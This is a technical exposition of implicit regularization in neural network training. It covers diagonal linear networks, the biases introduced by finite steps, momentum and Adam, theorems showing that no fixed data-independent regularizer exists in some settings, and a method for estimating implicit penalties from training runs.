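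The choice of α can determine whether a network learns anything useful. If only a few of many inputs are relevant, choosing the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm can identify them from far fewer examples than choosing the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

Woodworth and colleagues proved that for any dataset, if gradient flow reaches zero loss, it reaches the solution with the smallest value of

Q_α(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

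We can check this in the example. At the lowest point of Q_α on the line of solutions, the gradient of Q_α must be perpendicular to the line, so it is a multiple ν of the input x = (1, 2). The partial derivative of Q_α with respect to βᵢ is arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²). Setting this equal to xᵢν gives βᵢ = 2α² sinh(xᵢν), the formula we got by following the run.

### Is Q_α one objective or many?

The formula for Q_α contains no data, so for a given starting scale, the same function predicts the endpoint on every dataset that the network fits. If we swap the inputs so that the example is (2, 1), Q₁ correctly predicts that training will end at (0.803, 0.394). The stated loss, by contrast, is the same function from every start but changes with the data. A test that varied only the data and required the function to stay fixed would therefore favor Q_α over the loss as an account of the endpoint.

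But changing the scale α can reverse which of two solutions has the lower Q_α, and therefore which one training "prefers." At α = 1, (0.4, 0.8) has the lower value, about 0.198 compared with 0.245 for (0, 1). At α = 0.01, (0, 1) has the lower value, about 8.2 compared with 9.3 for (0.4, 0.8).

There is a case for calling the family a single objective. Every member is a rescaled copy of Q₁, because Q_α(β) = α²Q₁(β/α²). The stated loss also reverses its rankings when the data change, and nobody concludes that training has no objective. Q_α is much more informative than the moving bowl, the rule "squared distance to the point where this run ends". Given only α, Q_α predicts the endpoint on untried datasets, while the bowl needs a new center for each run.

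We still think it is better to call Q_α one law that describes many preferences. New data change the task that the programmer set, so the objective can reasonably change with them. The starting scale isn't part of the task, and an objective should at least determine which of two solutions to the same task is better.

The prediction also depends on the relative sizes of the starting values. Suppose u₁ and v₁ start twice as large as u₂ and v₂. If all of them are very large, training in the example ends near (1, 0.5) instead of (0.4, 0.8). If u₂ and v₂ start at 0.01, training ends at about (0.04, 0.98), still close to the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Woodworth and colleagues show that the relative sizes stop mattering as α goes to zero, so the ℓ1 norm is the most robust member of the family. But α may have to be exponentially small to get close to the ℓ1 solution. In deeper versions of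 the network, where each weight is a difference of cubes or higher powers, a moderately small α is enough.

In plain linear regression, training ends at the solution nearest to its start. That simpler rule, applied to the u's and v's, can't exactly replace the whole family Q_α. Woodworth and colleagues calculated the function the rule would imply and found that it resembles Q_α, agreeing with it in the limits of very large and very small α but differing in between.

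Their theorem covers only gradient flow. Later work by Even and others extended the analysis to finite steps and minibatches.

### How long classification remembers the start

Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, trained the same kind of network with an exponential loss and found that in practice classification often depends on α too, although the maximum-margin theorem seems to imply that it doesn't.

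The one-example problem shows why. With the loss e^(−s), where s = β₁ + 2β₂, the weights still follow βᵢ = 2α² sinh(xᵢν), but ν keeps growing because the loss never reaches zero. The second weight is always 2cosh(ν) times the first. This ratio starts at 2, which gives the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin, and grows without limit. In every run, the direction of β therefore approaches (0, 1), which has the largest margin when we divide the score by the ℓ1 norm of β.

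The ratio of the second weight to the first at a given loss depends heavily on α. When the loss reaches one in a million, the ratio is about 26 for α = 0.1, about 2.9 for α = 1, and 2.0002 for α = 10. For the ratio to reach 4 with α = 10, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻¹³⁵⁴, which is far below the smallest positive number the standard 64-bit format can store, about 10⁻³²⁴.

Moroshko and colleagues proved a general version of this for large α. What matters is the ratio

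μ = α²/log(1/ε)

where ε is the loss at which training stops. (For deeper networks, the depth D replaces the 2 in the exponent.) As long as the set of support vectors doesn't change along the way, training at that point has the largest margin as measured by Woodworth and colleagues' regularizer, with μ in place of α². So a run from a large start passes through the whole family in turn, from the ℓ2 norm to the ℓ1 norm. In simulations with three data points, getting close to the end of this path required a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴ from α = 1. From α = 100, even leaving the neighborhood of the ℓ2 solution required about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. The simulations could go this far because they divided each gradient by the loss.

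When the support vectors did change, the runs sometimes left the predicted path. With differences of cubes, some runs turned toward a solution that minimizes neither norm.

For this network, whether a regularizer survives a change of starting scale depends on when training stops. With unlimited training, the starting scale doesn't affect the final classifier, but at any loss a real run is likely to reach, two starting scales can give very different classifiers.

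### The penalty from finite steps

The regularizers so far come from following a smooth path. Gradient descent takes finite steps, and these add a preference of their own. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, credit Barrett and Dherin with the formula for the modified loss that Vardi described:

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

The extra term comes from the difference between one step of gradient descent and gradient flow followed for the same amount of time, η. Gradient descent uses the starting slope for the whole step, while gradient flow adjusts as the slope changes, which adds (η²/2)H∇L to its movement, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. To make the flow match the step, we have to subtract (η/2)H∇L from its velocity. This is the same as descending (η/4)‖∇L‖² in addition to L, because the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L. The remaining error in each step is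 of order η³.

This derivation works for any smooth loss, so the penalty has the same form and always favors smaller gradients, even when we change the starting point, the data or the network. Only its weight relative to the loss changes, in proportion to the step size.

The two-weight network from the previous section shows its effect. The loss is ½r², where r = ab − 1, and gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. If we add the penalty, the flow obeys

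d(a² − b²)/dt = −ηr²(a² − b²)

Over the time η that one step represents, this multiplies a² − b² by about 1 − η²r², the same factor we found for actual gradient descent. The penalty thus explains why finite steps make the two weights more equal in size.

The penalty changes which solution training reaches only by changing the path training takes. The gradient is zero at every zero-loss solution, so the penalty is zero there too. Under endpoint selection, the penalty therefore can't rank these solutions, and neither can the stated loss.

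Its accuracy depends on the step size. In the original toy problem, with squared error, we can compare the factor by which each description multiplies the error in one step.

| Step size | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Flow with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.082 | 0.004 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty removes about two thirds of the gap between gradient flow and the actual run. At 0.3, gradient flow doesn't describe the run with or without the penalty, because the actual error overshoots zero, which no smooth descent on this loss can do. At 0.5, the actual error grows, while the modified loss predicts that it will almost vanish.

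The same problem arises at the edge of stability, where large networks often train. Cattaneo and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothness assumptions behind such formulas may fail there. Cohen and colleagues' central flow for this regime penalizes sharpness instead of gradient size, with a weight that isn't a fixed multiple of η.

Momentum keeps the form of the penalty but makes it much stronger. If each step carries over a fraction β of the previous one, the run eventually moves about 1/(1 − β) times as far per step as it would without momentum. A formula from Cattaneo and colleagues implies that the penalty is (1 + β)/(1 − β) times as strong as in plain gradient descent at that larger step size, which is 19 times for the common setting β = 0.9.

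Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, trace the extra weight to the optimizer's memory. Momentum uses gradients computed at earlier parameters. They rewrite those gradients in terms of the current parameters, and the difference is a penalty on ‖∇L‖². With minibatches, they find a second penalty, on how much the gradient varies between batches. Batch size affects this variation, so the regularizer then depends on batch size as well as step size and momentum.

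### Adam and the change of sign

Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. β₁ and β₂, usually 0.9 and 0.999, determine how slowly past gradients fade from the two averages. If the gradient were constant, the division would leave only its sign, so Adam behaves roughly like sign descent. When the gradient changes, the two averages lag behind it by different amounts.

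The average age of the gradients in a running average is β/(1 − β) steps, which is 9 for β₁ = 0.9 and 999 for β₂ = 0.999. If the gradient is growing, the average in the numerator is slightly out of date and the one in the denominator is far out of date, so the denominator is too small and Adam takes longer steps. If the gradient is shrinking, the denominator is too large and the steps are shorter. Adam therefore moves faster into regions where gradients grow than into regions where they shrink.

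Cattaneo and colleagues derived the corresponding modified loss for training on the full dataset. While ε is small compared with the squared gradients, it is

L + η[β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)]‖∇L‖₁

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. The sum of slopes is also Harris's candidate G from earlier, though here it is only a correction to the loss. At the default settings the bracket is 9 − 999 = −990, so the extra term favors larger gradients instead of smaller ones. With β₂ = 0.95, a common choice for language models, the bracket is −10. If β₁ and β₂ are equal it is zero, and if β₁ is larger it is positive.

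The correction's sign can also change during a run with fixed settings. Late in training, the squared gradients may become small compared with ε. The denominator is then nearly constant, so its lag no longer matters, and the correction becomes a penalty on ‖∇L‖², as in gradient descent with momentum.

Cattaneo and colleagues tested the formula by training a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with the full gradient. Raising β₂ with β₁ fixed at 0.99 increased the peak size of the gradients and lowered test accuracy, while raising β₁ with β₂ fixed at 0.999 did the opposite. Both trends match the formula. But they kept β₁ and β₂ fairly close together to avoid large spikes in the loss, and left out settings for which Adam diverges, so the experiments support the formula only where training is reasonably stable.

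AdamW and Lion, an optimizer discovered by evolutionary search, both behave roughly like sign descent, but their memory has different effects. In their 2025 paper on memory, Cattaneo and Shigida found that AdamW has the same preference for larger gradients, whereas Lion has almost none. Lion takes the sign of a running average, and an out-of-date average still has the right sign unless the gradient has recently crossed zero, so the lag makes little difference.

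Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, add minibatch noise to the analysis and predict that the effect of β₂ depends on batch size. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, raising β₂ should weaken the preference for small gradients if the batch is much larger than twice the noise scale, and strengthen it if the batch is much smaller. The noise scale is the total variance of the gradients from single examples divided by the squared length of the full gradient. The prediction relies on several simplifications and covers the direction of the effect, not its size.

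They trained a small language model for several passes over the same text and found that higher values of β₂ mostly helped with small batches and hurt with large ones. They saw the same reversal in sharpness when they trained a 280-million-parameter model for a single pass over about 25 billion tokens, though they compared only two batch sizes.

The noise scale changes during training. In the earlier one-parameter model with correct answers 0 and 2, the variance of the single-example gradients is always 1 and the full gradient is θ − 1, so the noise scale is 1/(θ − 1)². Twice the noise scale is 0.5 at θ = 3 and 200 at θ = 1.1. A batch of 10 examples counts as large at the first point and small at the second, so the predicted effect of raising β₂ would reverse partway through the run.

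Whether Adam implicitly favors large or small gradients therefore depends on its settings. We could still write a single formula that takes β₁, β₂, ε, the step size and the batch size as inputs. Unlike Q_α, which always favors smaller weights in some sense, this formula can favor either large or small gradients. If we called it an objective, we would have to say that a programmer who changes β₂ from 0.999 to 0.9 has changed the purpose of training.

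### When the loss and the regularizer compete

In Woodworth and colleagues' network, Q_α identifies which of the equal-loss endpoints a completed run reaches, so it doesn't conflict with the loss over where the run ends. From α = 1, the loss falls to zero while Q₁ rises from zero to about 0.198, so Q₁ fails weak descent. In classification, the loss and the margin can improve together. From the start (3, 0) in the toy problem, the loss falls throughout while the margin rises from 1 toward 2.24.

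The loss and the regularizer do compete if training stops early. In the first run of the toy problem, which starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the regularizer is the distance from the start. After one step the parameters are (0.1, 0.2), which is the minimum of L + (5/2)‖θ‖². After two steps they are (0.15, 0.3), the minimum of L + (5/6)‖θ‖². The parameters at each step are a compromise between fitting the data and staying near the start, and the weight on staying near the start shrinks as training continues. Most problems don't match a penalized loss this exactly, but any run that stops before reaching zero loss fits the data less closely than it could have. We can't predict from the stated loss alone how large that gap will be, or which of the points with the same loss value the run will reach.

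They can also pull training toward different points. In Yang and colleagues' simulated valley, enough minibatch noise moved training away from the lowest point and toward flatter ones.

At the default settings, Adam's correction favors the large gradients that training on the stated loss eventually removes, so it may look like the most direct conflict. On the loss ½θ², with a step size of 0.001, the modified loss is ½θ² − 0.99|θ|. This describes the run fairly well at θ = 10. After a few thousand steps, the lag in Adam's denominator makes its steps about a tenth shorter than those of sign descent, as the formula predicts. But the modified loss is lowest at θ = 0.99 and θ = −0.99, and Adam doesn't stop at either. It continues toward θ = 0, where the stated loss is lowest. The formula assumes that the gradient changes little during the roughly 1,000 steps that the denominator averages over,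 but this close to zero the gradient changes by about its own size in that time.

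## Can it be proved that no fixed regularizer exists?

Most of the regularizers in the previous section failed when some condition changed, but a better-chosen function might have passed. Ruling that out requires proving that every function fails. Several theorems do this for particular networks and algorithms, using definitions very close to the counterfactual test.

### The test as a definition

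*Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) considers functions R(θ, θ₀) that may depend on the starting point θ₀ but not on the data. Such a function characterizes gradient flow if, for every dataset and starting point, the flow ends at the one minimum of the loss where R is smallest. This is endpoint selection, with the starting point and the data as the conditions.

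They also define a weaker version that allows ties. A constant function passes it for any algorithm that reaches a minimum of the loss, because the function has the same value at every minimum. Theorems that allow ties are therefore about whether any non-constant function passes.

Sometimes a fixed regularizer does exist. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) looked for regularizers that don't depend on step size or momentum, and found one for mirror descent, which takes its gradient steps in a transformed copy of the weights. One of their examples uses the data from our first toy problem (input (1, 2), correct answer 1), with the steps taken in the logarithms of the weights. The weights start at (1, 1), and every step changes their logarithms by a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights always have the form (z, z²). The only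 solution of that form with positive weights is (0.5, 0.25), so the run ends there at any step size for which it reaches zero loss.

Natural gradient descent follows the same path as mirror descent when the steps are infinitely small, but in this example it multiplies each slope by the corresponding weight instead of updating the weights' logarithms. If it takes one step of size 0.1 from (1, 1) and infinitely small steps after that, it ends at about (0.511, 0.245). The function that works for mirror descent at every step size therefore fails here.

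### Two endpoints that fit both datasets

The simplest impossibility proofs compare two datasets. Suppose solutions A and B both fit both datasets, and training from the same starting point ends at A on the first and at B on the second. If R is a regularizer, the first run shows that R(A) can't be larger than R(B), and the second shows that R(B) can't be larger than R(A). The two values must be equal, so R can't explain why training ended at A in one case and B in the other.

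Zhang and colleagues give an example with a single neuron whose output is a/(1 + e^(−wx)), where x is the input and w and a are the parameters. Training starts at w = 0.922 and a = 2.868. If the only training example has input 1 and correct answer 1, gradient flow ends near (0.08, 1.92). If it has input 12.307 and correct answer 1.4, w barely moves and the run ends near (0.92, 1.40). Both endpoints fit both examples. Letting R depend on the starting point doesn't help, because both runs start at the same point.

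Vardi and Shamir (2020) had already used this kind of argument in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* to rule out every regularizer except a constant function for a single ReLU neuron. The neuron has three weights, all starting at zero, and is trained on three examples.

| Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The first two examples force the first two weights to be 5 and −1. If γ is positive, any third weight below 1 gives the neuron a negative total on the third example, which ReLU turns into the correct answer, zero. So (5, −1, s) is a solution for every s below 1 and every positive γ.

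During training, however, the second weight rises before it falls to −1. While the third example's total is positive, its output is too high, so gradient flow pushes the third weight down. Once the total turns negative, the third example no longer affects training and the third weight stops moving. It ends at 0 if γ is 0, between −0.035 and −0.045 if γ is 1, and between −0.20 and −0.22 if γ is 5. Every one of these endpoints fits every one of these datasets, so R must have the same value at each endpoint.

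Vardi and Shamir extend this to all weights by using the fact that rotating the inputs rotates the whole path, and multiplying the correct answers by a positive number multiplies the endpoint by the same number. The equality therefore holds for many other pairs of points, and by linking these pairs they show that R can depend only on the length of the weight vector. R also can't decrease as the length grows, because the tied solutions extend to arbitrarily large lengths. Each link connects a vector to a slightly longer one (less than 0.1% longer for γ = 5) with the same value of R, so R must be constant between those two lengths. Repeating the link reaches any length, so R is constant everywhere except possibly at zero.

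In the same year, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, showed that convex losses can cause the same problem. One of their functions measures a skewed distance from the parameters to a half-line:

f(θ) = ½ min (d₁² + d₁d₂ + d₂²), where d = θ − (s, 1)

The minimum is over all s ≥ 0. Because of the product d₁d₂, gradient descent from (0, 0) moves right as well as up. With small steps it ends at about (0.19, 1), although the solution (0, 1) is closer to the start. If the loss is instead half the ordinary squared distance to the whole line at height 1, gradient descent goes straight up to (0, 1). Both points have zero loss on both functions, so R must have the same value at each. This rules out any strongly convex R, meaning one that curves upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Such an R would be lower at the point halfway between them,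 which also has zero loss.

Dauber and colleagues rotate the half-line and adjust its ends to rule out every R that meets a mild continuity condition and isn't constant away from zero. They then let R depend on the distribution the examples come from, but not on the particular sample. Strongly convex functions still fail with a probability of about 10% on a problem with more than one parameter for every ten examples. Other functions may work, but on a similar problem any R leaves a set of solutions that do at least as well as the one training found. This set is so large that choosing freely from it could lead to overfitting, so R alone wouldn't explain why training generalizes.

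### Adam and the learning rate

The most recent of these theorems is about Adam. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies two-class problems with homogeneous networks, in which scaling the parameters by c scales the score f(x; θ) by c^D. For linear and ReLU networks without bias terms, D is the depth. The labels yᵢ are 1 and −1, so yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) is positive when the network classifies example i correctly.

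They call R(θ) an implicit margin regularizer if it passes the following test. Take any dataset, and any run in which the loss goes to zero, the margin eventually stays above some positive number, and the direction of the parameters converges. Rescale the final direction so that the lowest value of yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) is exactly 1. The resulting point must satisfy the KKT conditions for this problem:

minimize R(θ) subject to yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i

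R must be the same function for every dataset and every qualifying run, so a single run can refute it. The definition is otherwise lenient. The endpoint has to satisfy the KKT conditions but doesn't have to minimize R, R needs only a mild form of smoothness, and runs that don't converge can't refute it. Even under this lenient definition, only constant functions qualify in some settings.

Whether a regularizer exists depends on how the learning rate changes during training. Gronich and Vardi let it vary roughly as t^α, where t is time, and find three regimes.

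| Regime | Range of α | Range at depth 3 | Regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | below 1/D − 1 | below −0.67 | squared size of the largest parameter |
| Intermediate | 1/D − 1 to 1/D − ½ | −0.67 to −0.17 | the same, under an extra assumption |
| Fast | above 1/D − ½ | above −0.17 | only constants, for the simplest linear network |

A constant learning rate has α = 0, so it falls in the fast regime for every network with a depth above 2.

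The result for the slow regime comes from an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026). When the learning rate decays this strongly, the network's scores change so slowly that Adam's two running averages keep up with the current gradient. Adam then behaves like sign descent and has the same margin, the ℓ∞ margin. In the intermediate regime, the proof also requires the gradient's direction to converge to a direction with no zero entries.

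### Why the fast regime has no regularizer

Let v be Adam's running average of a parameter's squared gradients, which decays at a rate set by β₂. Adam divides each step by √v. If the loss falls faster than √v can decay, √v stays large compared with the current gradient, so the steps shrink and the loss falls more slowly. Gronich and Vardi prove that the logarithm of the loss eventually falls by about ½ log(1/β₂) per step. With β₂ = 0.999, the loss then halves roughly every 1,400 steps, whatever the constant learning rate is.

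In the fast regime, the squared gradients shrink slightly faster than v decays, just enough that the later gradients add only a finite total to v after correcting for the decay. The corrected v of parameter j therefore approaches a fixed number ωⱼ that depends on the whole run, including its large early gradients. From then on, Adam is essentially gradient descent with momentum and a separate step-size multiplier, 1/√ωⱼ, for each parameter.

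For example, a linear network with one unit per layer multiplies the score u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ by the weights of the other layers. Suppose the training inputs are (2, 1) and (100, 0), both with label 1. In the runs that matter here, (2, 1) ends up with the lower score, so the late gradient for u is proportional to (2, 1). But early gradients from (100, 0) affect only u₁, so they raise ω₁ relative to ω₂. If they leave √ω₁ at 4 times √ω₂, u ends up in the direction (2/4, 1) = (0.5, 1). If a different start leaves the ratio at 20, the direction is (0.1, 1).

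Gronich and Vardi prove that training can reach any point on a whole section of the surface where the first input's score is 1, provided the starting point is chosen to suit and the large input is large enough. Every other example has a higher score there, so the KKT conditions require the gradient of R to be perpendicular to the surface, which means R can't change along it. Changing the first input gives other surfaces that connect with one another, so R must be constant for all positive weights with u₁ < u₂. A symmetry argument extends this to every parameter setting.

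They prove that, for linear networks of any width, any convex regularizer R that training minimizes must be constant. This rules out all squared norms, and therefore any margin of the usual kind, but R could still be nonconstant if it isn't convex.

They also prove that, in the fast regime, the final direction of any homogeneous network satisfies the KKT conditions for minimizing

½ Σⱼ √ωⱼ θⱼ²

under the same constraints. (The weight for a parameter whose ωⱼ is zero is arbitrary.) This is a margin like gradient descent's, except that each run has its own weights.

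To test these results, Gronich and Vardi trained three-layer ReLU networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, with ε, the small constant in Adam's divisor, set to zero. The ℓ∞ margin was largest with the slow schedule and smallest with the fast ones, as the theory predicts. They also took the weights √ωⱼ from the end of one run with a constant learning rate and used them to measure the margins of that run and four others. The run that supplied the weights had the largest margin, but this was not the case with a slow schedule.

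The theorems assume ε is zero. With the usual value of 10⁻⁸, ε eventually dominates and should push training toward gradient descent's margin, as Tsilivis and colleagues observed. But the margins stayed, for most of training, similar to those without ε, and the ℓ∞ margin still separated the three regimes at the end.

### Chaos near the critical step size

When gradient descent takes very large steps, there can also be no simple rule for which solutions it favors. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* analyzes models that include our two-weight network, with the loss ½(ab − 1)². For almost every starting point, there is a critical step size below which gradient descent reaches a solution and above which it fails to. For (3.2, 0.3), where we earlier used a step size of 0.2, the critical value is about 0.387.

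If we train with exactly that step size, every neighborhood of (3.2, 0.3), however small, contains starts that lead to solutions of every possible length √(a² + b²). It also contains starts that lead to (0, 0), which isn't a solution. A random draw has zero probability of hitting some kinds of starts, including those that lead to solutions with a sharpness above 2/η. But the final sharpness still has a positive probability of falling in any given interval between 2, the lowest possible value, and about 5.2.

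This happens because a gradient step can stretch a region of parameter space and fold it over itself. Repeating the step mixes nearby starting points, so measuring the starting point more precisely doesn't make the endpoint predictable.

The result also limits regularizers that depend on the start. If R changed continuously with both the start and the solution, then at a start on the border between success and failure, solutions of every length would have to tie for the lowest value of R, because starts arbitrarily close to it lead to all of those lengths.

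Adding a penalty on the size of the weights doesn't restore a simple preference. If the penalty isn't too large, the two-weight network has two best solutions. Runs that converge to one of them may reach the one nearer to the start or the one farther from it, and starts near some points on the border can lead to either. With steps less than half the size that guarantees convergence, almost every start leads to the nearer solution.

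The paper also describes training a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, using the same initialization and many step sizes. Over a range of fairly large step sizes, the final sharpness stayed close to 2/η. At even larger step sizes, it ranged over almost every value below 2/η and changed a lot with small changes in step size. So 2/η was still an upper limit at these step sizes, but training no longer favored a particular sharpness.

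### Letting the regularizer depend on the path

A defender of implicit regularizers could reply that the requirement in these theorems is too strict, because R could reasonably depend on the path or the settings. Letting R depend on the settings alone isn't enough for Adam, because Gronich and Vardi's theorem for the simplest linear network already assumes a fixed learning-rate schedule and fixed β values. Their proof changes only the starting point and the data.

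Dependence on the path can be informative. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) extends Woodworth and colleagues' result to finite steps and minibatches. It shows that training approximately minimizes the same function Q_α, but with a separate effective starting scale for each weight. Each step multiplies the square of that scale by |1 − x²|, where x is the step size times the slope of the minibatch loss with respect to the weight. Finite steps made the two weights of the earlier network more equal by a factor of the same form.

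The effective scales are known exactly only after the run, but Even and colleagues argue that their result is still more useful than a trivial description such as "the distance to the endpoint". Their formula can be used to analyze how step size and noise change the scales. In their experiments, only a few of the inputs mattered, and larger steps helped minibatch training find a good solution but made full-gradient training worse.

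The test becomes trivial if R may depend on both the start and the data without further restriction. Vardi and Shamir point out that R could then be 0 at the parameters training returns and 1 everywhere else. This works for any deterministic algorithm, including one that chooses among solutions by an arbitrary rule. It is a cruder version of the earlier moving bowl. The test is still trivial if R depends on the path instead, because for fixed settings the start and data (and the seed, if the algorithm uses minibatches) determine the path.

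The weighted margin doesn't go that far, because its form is fixed and only the weights √ωⱼ vary. It rules out some directions whatever weights we choose. For a linear classifier with the single input (1, 2), the direction with the largest weighted margin is (1/√ω₁, 2/√ω₂), which always has two positive entries. Only half of the directions that classify the input correctly have two positive entries. For a single input with 20 nonzero entries, the share that some choice of weights can produce is about one in 524,000.

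But the formula doesn't determine which of the remaining directions training will reach. For that we need the weights, which Gronich and Vardi took from the end of the run in their experiment. A stronger test would estimate the weights partway through a run and then predict its final direction.

Even if such predictions succeeded, we would consider the weighted margin a law rather than the objective of training, as we did with Q_α, because its weights can differ between two runs with the same data and settings.

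### What remains possible

None of these theorems is evidence against the stated loss, since they concern which solution training reaches among those that fit the data. They also apply only to particular combinations of network and algorithm. Gradient descent on a linear classifier still has its maximum-margin regularizer, and Adam has one if its learning rate decays strongly enough. Gronich and Vardi leave open whether Adam's regularizer in the intermediate regime needs their extra assumption, and what happens in networks that aren't homogeneous.

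A function can still approximate what training minimizes even when no function describes it exactly. Vardi and Shamir prove that whenever gradient flow on their ReLU neuron reaches zero loss, it ends at most twice as far from the start as the nearest solution. The distance to any solution never grows during training, as with convex losses, and the factor of two follows from the triangle inequality. In their example with γ = 5, the final weights are less than 0.1% longer than the shortest solution, so distance from the start describes that run very well even though it is not an exact regularizer.

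The theorems also require R to work in every case, and the cases that defeat it can be unusual. Gronich and Vardi's proof, for example, needs a sufficiently large input. Zhang and colleagues show that for several common kinds of neuron with two parameters, two slightly different training examples can't share two solutions that are close together, so this kind of failure wouldn't show up if we changed the data only a little. On the view that a disposition need only hold in a suitable proportion of cases, a regularizer that failed this rarely could still count.

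Near the critical step size, failures also occur on data that wasn't specially built, because nearby starting points can lead to very different solutions. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* suggests studying the distribution of endpoints over many random starting points instead. That distribution could be concentrated on certain solutions even where a single run's endpoint is unpredictable.

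## What happens when the same training is repeated under different conditions?

When no theorem applies, as with most networks people use, we can only repeat training under different conditions and measure what changes. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to estimate an implicit regularizer from training runs instead of deriving it.

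### Matching gradients

Rudoler and colleagues treat the weights at the end of a run as the minimum of L + R, where L is the stated loss and R is an unknown penalty. At a minimum the slopes cancel, so

∇R(θ) = −∇L(θ)

The right-hand side is easy to compute. The researcher then picks a family of penalties, such as (λ/2)‖θ‖², and looks for the λ that makes the two sides match as closely as possible. To judge the match, they use

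R²_grad = 1 − ‖∇L + ∇R‖² / ‖∇L‖²

This equals 1 if the penalty accounts for all of the remaining slope and 0 if it does no better than having no penalty.

In the first toy problem, one step of size 0.1 from (0, 0) leads to (0.1, 0.2), where the gradient of the loss is (−0.5, −1). The weight penalty's gradient with λ = 5 is (0.5, 1), which cancels it exactly, so the fit is perfect. One step from (1, 1) leads to (0.8, 0.6), where the gradient of the loss is (1, 2). The best λ is then −2, which would reward large weights, and the fit is only 0.8. A penalty on the squared distance from the starting point fits both runs perfectly with λ = 5. A perfect fit to one run is therefore weak evidence for a penalty, and comparing estimates from several runs is one way to carry out the counterfactual test.

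To check the method, Rudoler and colleagues trained networks with penalties they added to the loss themselves. The method accurately recovered medium-strength penalties. Very weak penalties left too little trace in the weights, and very strong ones pushed so many weights toward zero that two kinds of penalty became hard to tell apart.

### One run or several

Their clearest result on implicit regularization concerns early stopping in linear regression. Earlier work by Ali and others predicts that if gradient descent starts at zero and stops after t steps, its weights minimize the squared error plus a quadratic penalty. In a direction where the loss has curvature s, the weight of this penalty is

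s / ((1 − ηs)⁻ᵗ − 1)

In the toy problem, s is 5, so the formula gives 5 after one step and 5/3 after two, matching the penalized losses we found earlier. With several weights, the penalty is a symmetric matrix that depends on the inputs, the step size and the stopping time, but not on the correct answers.

A single run isn't enough to determine this matrix. Suppose the inputs are (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), all three correct answers are 1, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. One step of size 0.1 from zero leads to (0.3, 0.1), where the gradient is (−2, −0.4). That gives two equations, but the matrix has three unknown entries. If we assume each weight has a separate penalty, the penalty strengths are about 6.67 and 4. Minimizing the loss plus this penalty gives exactly (0.3, 0.1), so the penalty seems to be right.

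However, the true matrix has 7 in both diagonal positions and −1 in the other two. The mistake shows up when we change the third answer from 1 to −1. The run goes to (0.1, 0.3), while the separate penalties predict (0.06, 0.42). The true matrix predicts both runs correctly, and the four equations from the two runs are enough to determine it.

Rudoler and colleagues did the same with 10 weights and 1,000 training examples. They kept the inputs fixed, drew new correct answers for each run and stopped every run after 500 steps. With 10 weights, the matrix has 55 independent entries, and each run supplies 10 equations. Ten runs were enough to recover the predicted matrix. From a single run they estimated 10 separate penalties, which differed from the predicted matrix but reproduced that run's weights exactly.

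They also tried making new datasets by resampling examples from a single dataset. This worked less well, partly because resampling changes the inputs and therefore the matrix, and partly because the runs were too similar. Unless the data were quite noisy, the estimate from 100 runs was farther from the predicted matrix than a matrix of zeros would have been.

### Finite steps and dropout

The method can also compare single training steps with the steps that would have occurred without the feature under study. Rudoler and colleagues used this comparison to check the finite-step penalty from earlier, (η/4)‖∇L‖². They trained networks with five hidden layers on images of handwritten digits, using six widths and step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. From each trained network, they took five steps with the full gradient and compared each step with gradient flow over the same time. The estimated weight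 of the penalty matched the predicted η/4.

They describe this as a check on their method, and it isn't evidence that the penalty explains where training ends up. In the toy problem, the same calculation gives a weight of 0.00246 at a step size of 0.01 (predicted 0.0025) and 0.0213 at 0.1 (predicted 0.025). At 0.5 it gives 0.063, about half the prediction, even though the run diverges. The experiment also excluded networks that failed to reach 90% accuracy on their training data, so it can't show whether the formula holds for unsuccessful runs.

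Rudoler and colleagues had less favorable results for dropout. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step, and in linear models it acts much like a ridge penalty, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. They trained 480 digit classifiers with different dropout rates, depths, widths and seeds, and fitted a ridge penalty to each. The penalty explained only a small part of the remaining gradient.

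They then retrained ten of the networks from the same initial weights, with the fitted penalty in place of dropout. The median accuracy on test images was 98.35% with dropout, 97.86% with neither dropout nor a penalty, and 97.85% with the penalty. The penalty did worse than dropout for all ten seeds. The retrained networks also disagreed with the originals on a median of about 1.7% of test images, even though all of them classified every training image correctly.

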